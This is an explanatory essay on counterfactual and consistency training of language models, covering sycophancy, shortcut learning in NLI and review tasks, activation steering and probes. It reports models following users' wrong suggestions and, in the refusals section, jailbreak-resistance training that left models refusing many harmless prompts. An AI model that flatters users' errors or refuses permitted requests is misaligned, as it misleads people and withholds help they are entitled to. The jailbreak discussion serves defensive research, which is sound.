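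Because every training pair keeps the same answer, a model could learn to give less weight to what users say. Chua and colleagues found that accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on tasks where the model has to repeat a user's mistakes. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) states a similar concern in its title. Adding label-flipping pairs, in which the user supplies information that should change the answer, would reward the model for distinguishing useful remarks from irrelevant ones.

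### The source of the answers

Irpan and colleagues applied the same training to newer models and varied who wrote the answers. They also tested two methods that use the pairs differently. Activation consistency training compares the model's internal activations for the two versions of a prompt:

loss = average of ‖*h*(with cue) − *h*₀(without cue)‖²

Here *h* is the model's activations during training, *h*₀ is the original model's activations, and the average covers all layers and the shared text that ends both prompts. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) instead trains the model to prefer the answer it gave without the cue to the answer it gave with the cue.

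The table shows how often the models avoided the user's wrong suggestion, and their accuracy on MMLU without any suggestion.

| Training | Gemma 3 27B, avoids suggestion | Gemma 3 27B, MMLU | Gemini 2.5 Flash, avoids suggestion | Gemini 2.5 Flash, MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 81.4 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers | 73.0 | 79.7 | 81.4 | 66.4 |
| Model's own answers | 79.5 | 82.3 | 89.2 | 89.1 |
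| Activation consistency | 80.1 | 83.3 | 86.7 | 87.8 |
| DPO | 72.5 | 82.9 | 73.0 | 89.6 |

Training on GPT-3.5's answers made Gemini follow wrong suggestions more often than before, while training on its own answers made it follow them less often. The loss on MMLU could come from the mistakes of GPT-3.5, the weaker model, or from its style of answering, and this comparison does not separate the two. Gemma 3 27B lost much less, so a team can't assume that every model will lose as much.

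The experiment has no arm trained on the models' own answers to prompts without cues, so the improvements of 11.7 points for Gemma 3 27B and 3.2 for Gemini include any gain from ordinary fine-tuning. In the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiment, ordinary fine-tuning produced about a third of the improvement on the trained cue. The share could be higher or lower for these models.

Activation consistency training uses no written answers, so the source of the answers can't explain its 12.3-point gain for Gemma 3 27B. Its loss does use the pairing, but the experiment had no control with mismatched prompts, so it doesn't show how much correct matching contributed. More explicit contrasts don't always give better results. Adding the rejected answer through DPO gave worse results than training on the preferred answer alone for both models in the table, but better results for the much smaller Gemma 2 2B (72.0%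 against 61.7%). These differences can't be attributed to pairing alone either, because the loss also changed.

### Refusals

Irpan and colleagues also trained models to resist jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, for example as role-play. Each pair was a harmful request and a copy wrapped in a jailbreak. They kept only the pairs in which the model refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one, which left 830 to 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. They then trained the model to answer the wrapped request with the refusal it had given to the plain one.

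For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the success rate of attacks on the ClearHarm test fell from 67.8% to 2.9%, but the model also answered fewer harmless requests. The share it answered fell from 89.5% to 77.9% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and from 98.1% to 73.1% on harmless WildJailbreak prompts written in the style of jailbreaks. These two sets have only 86 and 105 prompts, respectively, but the WildJailbreak decline amounts to about 26 prompts. The researchers note that their rule for choosing the best run is partly responsible for the declines, since some milder settings reduced helpfulness less.

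Every wrapped request in the training data was harmful and every correct response was a refusal, so a model may have learned the shortcut of refusing anything that looks like a jailbreak. That would explain why Gemini lost more on the WildJailbreak prompts than on XSTest. Gemma 3 27B shows the same pattern, falling from 97.1% to 89.4% on the WildJailbreak prompts with no change on XSTest.

After Gemini was trained on refusals from the older Gemini 2.0 Flash, attacks on ClearHarm succeeded 11.2% of the time, and the model still answered 87.5% of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. Training it on its own refusals instead led to fewer successful attacks but also fewer answers to harmless prompts, so which refusals seem better depends on which of the two is measured.

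The experiment has no ordinary-data arm, in which the model would train on the same number of plain harmful requests with its own refusals. Without that arm, the fall in successful attacks is a raw gain, and some of it may come from practice at refusing anything. The researchers say they left out harmless requests that look harmful, which developers normally add, to compare the methods in isolation.

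Those harmless requests could also form counterfactual pairs with the harmful ones. For example, a question about getting into a neighbour's locked car could be paired with a question about getting into your own. A matched arm would contain both questions in the same jailbreak wrapper, with a refusal for the first and a helpful answer for the second. An unmatched arm would have equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, in the same wrappers and with answers from the same model, but on unrelated subjects. The difference between the two arms' scores would be the pairing effect. Pair consistency is a suitable measure because a model that refuses both requests gets no credit. The jailbreak experiment has neither arm, so it can't show whether matching the requests would help a model refuse the harmful one without refusing the harmless one.

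## What the controls show about the rule a model has learned

A model that refuses every disguised harmful request in a test may have learned to recognise harm, or only to recognise the disguise. If every disguised request in the test is harmful, both rules give the same answers. A positive edit effect shows that the edits changed the model's answers on the test, but not which rule produces them.

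In a simple NLI example, the premise is that two children are eating a pizza, and the model has to decide whether the hypothesis contradicts it. The answer is "contradiction" under the negation rule if the hypothesis contains a negation, and under the meaning rule if the two sentences conflict.

| Hypothesis | Negation? | Conflict? | Negation rule | Meaning rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The children are eating. | No | No | No contradiction | No contradiction |
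| The children are not eating. | Yes | Yes | Contradiction | Contradiction |
| The children are not asleep. | Yes | No | Contradiction | No contradiction |
| The children are asleep. | No | Yes | No contradiction | Contradiction |

Suppose the editors create contradictions only by adding "not", so every training and test pair is like "eating" and "not eating". Both rules then get every pair right, so accuracy and pair consistency are the same whichever rule the model has learned. A larger test of the same kind wouldn't distinguish them either.

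Two other rules fit these pairs, one requiring both a negation and a conflict and the other requiring either. In general, if examples have *n* yes/no features and the data contains *m* of the 2ⁿ possible combinations, the number of rules that fit perfectly is 2 to the power (2ⁿ − *m*). Here *n* and *m* are both 2, which gives four rules. Training makes some of these rules much more likely than others, but the test score doesn't show which one the model has learned.

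Film reviews have the same problem. When Kaushik and colleagues had workers edit negative reviews to make them positive, the words the workers most often removed included "bad", "worst" and "waste", and those they most often added included "great", "best" and "amazing". A model could get many of these pairs right by counting such words, without working out what the reviewer thought of the film.

### Training on one edit type and testing on others

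To see how far the learned rule extends, Joshi and He trained RoBERTa on one type of edit and tested it on others. Each edited training set had 700 SNLI seeds and 700 edits of a single type, and the control had 1,400 ordinary SNLI examples. The table gives average accuracy over five runs. Each column is a separate test set containing seeds and one type of edit.

| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
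|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 75.2 | 74.9 | 76.8 | 74.4 | 69.3 | 65.8 |
| Word swaps | 79.7 | 68.6 | 71.5 | 69.9 | 66.0 | 61.8 |
| Insertions | 67.8 | 79.3 | 70.5 | 66.3 | 55.0 | 69.8 |
| Phrase replacements | 77.1 | 76.4 | 75.3 | 71.3 | 66.8 | 70.2 |

Training on insertions raised accuracy on insertions by 4.4 points but lowered it by 7.3 points on word swaps and 14.3 on negation. A model that had learned to compare the two sentences' meanings should have done at least as well as the control on every type. This model seems to have learned a narrower rule, as the linear model predicts when edits cover only some of the robust features.

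The insertion arm also did better than the control on deletions, but deletions are hardly a new type for it, because swapping the two members of an insertion pair produces a deletion pair. Similarly, Joshi and He attribute the good results from phrase replacements to the breadth of that category, which covers many of the changes in the other categories.

The control in this table used a single sample of SNLI, which turned out to be a favourable one. Joshi and He repeated the experiment with five different samples, and the control's average was lower on all six test sets, by up to 5.2 points. The edit effects from the repeated experiment are quite different:

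| Training data | Word swaps | Insertions | Phrase replacements | Quantities | Negation | Deletions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word swaps | 6.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Insertions | −4.0 | 7.6 | −2.1 | −1.0 | −9.0 | 5.2 |
| Phrase replacements | 2.2 | 5.2 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 0.5 | 6.8 |

Joshi and He say that most of the trends held, and edits still helped most on their own type or a closely related one. But all the losses from training on word swaps have become gains, and only training on insertions still does harm. It lowers performance on word swaps, with a 95% interval of about −7.3 to −0.7 points across samples. The loss on negation is larger, at 9 points, but that is only about seven of the test set's 80 examples. The evidence for a narrow rule is therefore fairly good for insertions and weak for the other two types.

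Even the insertion result depends on the rest of the training data. When insertions made up a tenth of a training set of 7,000 examples, the model trained on them and the control both scored 77.3% on negation.

On BoolQ, Joshi and He kept the training set at 9,427 questions, 683 of which were edits of one type. Training on word swaps raised accuracy by 11.6 points on test questions with word swaps and by 11.8 on those with phrase replacements. Training on negation edits raised accuracy by 10.3 points on negation but lowered it by 2.6 on word swaps and 2.2 on phrase replacements. The word-swap result could mean that the model learned a broad rule, or that it got used to edited questions, because every test set contained edits from the same project.

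Mixing edit types can make narrow rules less successful during training. In the experiment that added edit types one at a time, a model trained on all six types did better on MNLI than one trained on the same amount of ordinary SNLI data. The experiment started with insertions, which transferred worst, so part of the improvement as types were added may have come from having fewer insertions.

### A shortcut that the edits strengthened

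The negation rule is a shortcut in SNLI because contradiction is the most common label among seeds whose hypothesis contains "no", "not" or "n't". Joshi and He found that including the edits made contradiction even more common among examples with these words. They then tested the models on two sets of examples where the shortcut fails: the "and false is not true" set that Huang and colleagues also used, and MNLI examples whose hypothesis contains a negation but does not contradict the premise.

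| Training data (same size) | "And false is not true" | MNLI examples with a negation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SNLI | 57.5 | 63.3 |
| Seeds and edits | 49.6 | 55.7 |

The edits lowered accuracy by nearly 8 points on both. The MNLI result is more informative about normal use because people wrote those sentences without trying to trick a model. The sentences are like "The children are not asleep" in the first table, where the negation rule and the meaning rule give different answers.

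A model that followed only the negation rule would get none of those MNLI examples right, but this model got more than half right. It presumably combined several cues and gave negation more weight after training on the edits. Measuring how much a real model relies on a shortcut is therefore often more useful than looking for a single rule.

The edits also strengthened the link between entailment and word overlap. Among examples where more than 90% of the hypothesis's words occurred in the premise, a larger share were labeled entailment in the edits than in the seeds. But models trained with and without the edits both got fewer than 10% of the misleading examples in HANS right, so any further harm could lower the score only slightly.

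The same edits had given BERT an edit effect of 11.7 points on edited sentence pairs. A team that tested only on those pairs would have missed the stronger negation shortcut.

### Hiding part of the input

Another way to look for a shortcut is to hide the part of the input that a correct rule needs. In NLI, nobody can tell whether a hypothesis follows without reading the premise. A model that sees only hypotheses and still beats guessing must be using regularities in how people wrote them. Kaushik and colleagues trained a Bi-LSTM in this way on several sets and obtained these accuracies:

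| Training data | Original test | Edited premises | Edited hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the largest class) | 34.7 | 34.6 | 34.6 |
| 8,300 ordinary examples | 60.2 | 20.5 | 46.6 |
| 8,300 seeds and edits | 44.0 | 25.8 | 43.2 |
| 6,600 edits without seeds | 32.4 | 35.1 | 33.4 |

With the number of examples held at 8,300, accuracy on the original test fell from 60.2% to 44.0%. The amount of data can't explain this fall, so it is good evidence that the edits weakened the shortcut. The fall is unsurprising, because three of the five versions of each seed share a hypothesis but have different labels. Some of the shortcut survived, since 44.0% is 9.3 points above the accuracy from always choosing the largest class.

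The low scores on edited premises have the same cause. The unchanged hypothesis still suggests the old label, which is wrong for every edited premise.

The Bi-LSTM's score measures how much the hypotheses reveal about the labels, but a team would use a model that sees both sentences, and that model may or may not use this information. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't* (2022), Srikanth and Rudinger took examples that a partial-input model got right and edited the context so that a different label was correct. Models trained on the full input still used the context, even when the rest of the example strongly suggested the old label. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) later found that full-input models may still rely on such shortcuts, depending on the task and the data.

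A hypothesis-only model can also miss a shortcut. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) adds a code word to both the premise and the hypothesis, creating a shortcut that a full-input model can easily use but that can't be detected from the hypothesis alone. Real data can have similar patterns. In SNLI, a hypothesis-only model solved examples it had previously got wrong when it was also given only the last noun of the premise.

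For BERT itself, the better evidence is its 20-point edit effect on edited premises, although its training set contained the same type of edit.

Kaushik and colleagues ran a related test on film reviews. They deleted the words that editors had changed and trained classifiers on the remaining text, which should fit either label. An SVM got 57.8% of the original test reviews right, a Bi-LSTM 60.2%, and BERT 49.2%, which is no better than guessing. The SVM and Bi-LSTM must have used shortcuts, or traces of the opinion that the editors had left in place.

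### Whether a model can recognise edited text

Kaushik and colleagues also worried that a model might learn to tell edited text from original text and apply a different rule to each. On film reviews, naive Bayes could tell the two apart 69.2% of the time, an SVM 67.4%, and BERT 77.3%.

To see how recognition could raise a score, suppose that genre gives the correct label for 80% of the seeds. Because each copy has the opposite label but the same genre, the opposite of what genre suggests is correct for 80% of the copies. A model could follow genre in text that looks original and reverse it in text that looks edited. If it recognised 77.3% of each kind, its accuracy over equal numbers of both would be:

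0.773 × 0.8 + 0.227 × 0.2 = 66.4%

Following genre everywhere would give 50%. Recognising edits would therefore add 16 points without any attention to the reviewer's opinion.

This rule cannot account for all of BERT's performance. Even if genre predicted every seed's label, a model that relied on the rule and recognised 77.3% of the reviews correctly would be only 77.3% accurate. BERT's paired arm scored at least 88.5% on both kinds of review, and it also beat the control on Amazon, Twitter and Yelp, where the rule would not help. Recognition could still have contributed to the 9.0-point edit effect on edited reviews, perhaps by deciding cases in which BERT was unsure.

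### Tests on which rival rules disagree

More test pairs help only if the rival rules give different answers on some of them. So a team has to list the rules it suspects and find examples on which each would fail.

| Suspected rule | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| A negation means contradiction | Hypotheses with "not" that follow from the premise |
| The hypothesis alone determines the label | One hypothesis with several premises that need different labels |
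| Any edit changes the answer | Label-preserving edits, such as "kids" for "children" |
| Only the feature edited in training matters | Edit types left out of training |
| Text that looks edited needs the opposite label | Edits by people with other habits, and unedited text from a new source |

A model trained on edited examples may learn the habits of whoever wrote the edits, so it is useful to test it on edits written by someone else. Wang and colleagues trained models on edits written by language models, then tested them on edits written by people. In topic classification, the models trained with edits generally did better than the base model in every language. Familiarity with the language models' style probably doesn't explain a gain on human edits, but extra training data still could.

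A model that fails one of these tests relies on the suspected rule at least some of the time, provided the labels are correct and the examples aren't just harder. Passing makes it less likely that the model relies on that rule, but it may still rely on another that nobody has listed.

### Changing a model's internal activations

Researchers can read a linear classifier's rule from its weights, as they did with "horror" and "romance" in the film reviews. A language model has too many weights to read this way, but researchers can change its internal activations and see whether its answers change.

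*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* does this for declining to answer, using three reasons to decline: an ambiguous question, a question about something fictional and a harmful request. For example, "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, while a question about "the 2006 film *Casino Royale*" is clear. For each reason, the paper calculates a direction in the activations of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, from 64 pairs of matched prompts.

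The researchers then added each direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model answered other prompts. In some middle layers, adding it made the model decline more often, and subtracting it had the opposite effect. Random directions of the same length had no clear effect, so the change didn't come simply from disturbing the activations. In every comparison, directions calculated from prompts in unrelated datasets had smaller effects than those from matched prompts.

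This is evidence that activity along these directions influences whether the model declines. The comparison between matched and unmatched prompts is less conclusive because the test prompts were constructed in the same way as the matched ones. This gives the matched directions the same kind of advantage that a paired arm has on edited text. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test other kinds of prompt or establish what the directions represent.

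The meaning of a direction is hard to establish. For example, with the direction for harmful requests subtracted, the model answered a harmless question about a fictional film character by inventing an actress. That direction may therefore represent something more general, such as caution. The most effective directions for the three reasons overlap slightly, with cosine similarities between 0.09 and 0.19, while those of random directions in a space of this size usually differ from zero by only about 0.02.

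A team could use the same method to check the effect of counterfactual training. It would calculate a direction for genre from matched reviews that differ only in genre, then remove that direction from the models in the paired and ordinary-data arms. If training on the counterfactual edits had weakened the genre shortcut, removing the direction should change fewer answers in the paired arm than in the ordinary-data arm. Removing random directions would again serve as a control.

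### When a successful probe has its own shortcut

A probe, a small classifier trained to read information from another model's activations, can also learn a shortcut. Sion had Gemma-4-31B choose between two routes through a small network of states and looked for information about the rejected route in the activations just before the answer. Sion first targeted the state at the end of that route. In all 300 pilot puzzles, this state had the smallest reward printed in the prompt, so a probe could have found it without following the route. Sion therefore chose a state in the middle of the route.

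A later probe correctly identified the state on the unchosen route in both members of 68.8% of pairs. But the network had only two states at that depth, one on each route. A control that identified the state on the chosen route and then picked the other one got 81.8% of the pairs right, so the probe might have used only information about the route the model chose.

Sion then designed pairs of puzzles to rule out this explanation. In each pair, the correct answer switched, but the model's choice and the activations representing the two possible answers stayed the same. A probe that used only the choice and those activations would give the same answer for both puzzles and be right exactly half the time. The actual probe also received the activations just before the model's answer. It was right 52.1% of the time, which isn't clearly better than guessing (p = 0.18).

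The model may still have had information about the rejected route despite this result. When the changed rules came earlier in the prompt, so that the activations for the possible answers could differ, the probe was right 70.3% of the time. A different kind of probe might succeed where this one failed. Even a successful probe wouldn't show that the model used the information to choose. To show that, researchers would have to change the relevant activations and see whether the choice changed.

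### When a rule only has to work in use

A practical reply is that it doesn't matter which rule a model has learned if the rule works on the cases where the model is used. Kaushik and colleagues point out that standard statistics doesn't distinguish shortcuts from other predictive features. A shortcut that continues to hold is as useful for prediction as any other feature.

The accuracy a model can lose by learning the wrong rule is also limited. If two rules disagree on 1% of cases, their accuracies can differ by at most 1 percentage point. Suppose a team draws 500 cases at random from actual use, and the negation rule and the meaning rule agree on all of them. The team can then be 95% confident that the rules disagree on less than about 0.6% of cases in actual use (roughly 3 divided by 500).

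This may be enough for a team that wants to count favourable reviews on one website, if the reviews stay similar and a few errors don't matter. But a paired perturbation test can't provide the estimate because editors chose its changes deliberately, so the team also needs a random sample of ordinary cases.

The reply is weaker when a model will get inputs from new sources, when rare errors do serious harm, or when people can search for its failures. A model that refuses anything resembling a jailbreak may do well until an attacker writes one in a style the model doesn't recognize. The reply also doesn't support claims about what a model has learned, because a model can be accurate enough for its job without learning the contrast its training pairs were meant to teach.

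### Reading a null result

When the paired arm does no better than the ordinary-data arm, the edits may have been poor. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) compares several editing methods on a task where a model judges the opinion expressed about one aspect of something, such as a restaurant's service.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Counterfactual pairs |
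|---|---|---|
| Original only | 87.2 | 62.8 |
| With edits from a word list | 86.8 | 64.1 |
| With edits from a prompted language model | 87.6 | 68.7 |
| With validated edits | 88.4 | 74.6 |

Edits from the word list added 1.3 points on counterfactual pairs, while validated edits added 11.8. Neither gain can be attributed to the edits themselves, because the comparison has no arm with additional ordinary data. It does show that a null result for one set of edits may not apply to another, so a team that tried only the word list might conclude too early that edits don't help.

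Training on too few edit types can also produce a null result, because gains on one type can cancel losses on others. In the repeated experiment by Joshi and He, training on insertions raised accuracy on a test of all edit types by only 1.1 points, which is within the variation between samples. The separate tests had shown a gain of 7.6 points on insertions and a loss of 9.0 on negation. Reporting results by edit type would reveal such cancellation.

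A third possibility is that the ordinary data already covers the feature the editors changed. In that case, the control should do well on pairs that test the feature, and the edit effect should be larger with smaller training sets. Joshi and He found that their control's accuracy on negation rose from 69.3% with 1,400 ordinary examples to 77.3% with 7,000, so the extra ordinary data taught the model some of what it needed to handle negation. Stronger pretraining could do the same, which is one reason a null result with a current model may not mean that the edits were bad.

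The experiment may also have been unable to detect an effect. Sion therefore required the probe to identify a state on the chosen route from among 12 possibilities at least 80% of the time. In the first round its accuracy was only 39.9%, so Sion treated its failure on the rejected route as inconclusive. With more data and a different layer, accuracy rose to 88.6%, which made the later null result more informative. Sion still decided against a final test, because even with 600 new puzzle families it would have had only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one observed.

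A team comparing training arms could run a similar check with an artificial shortcut. For example, it could add a meaningless word to 80% of the negative seed reviews and 20% of the positive ones, and keep the word in the edited copies. The ordinary-data arm would get the word in the same proportions. The team would then test both arms on a set in which the word appears mostly in positive reviews. The edits should cancel the shortcut, so the paired arm should do better. If the experiment can't detect even that difference, finding no edit effect on natural shortcuts is only weak evidence that the edits don't help.
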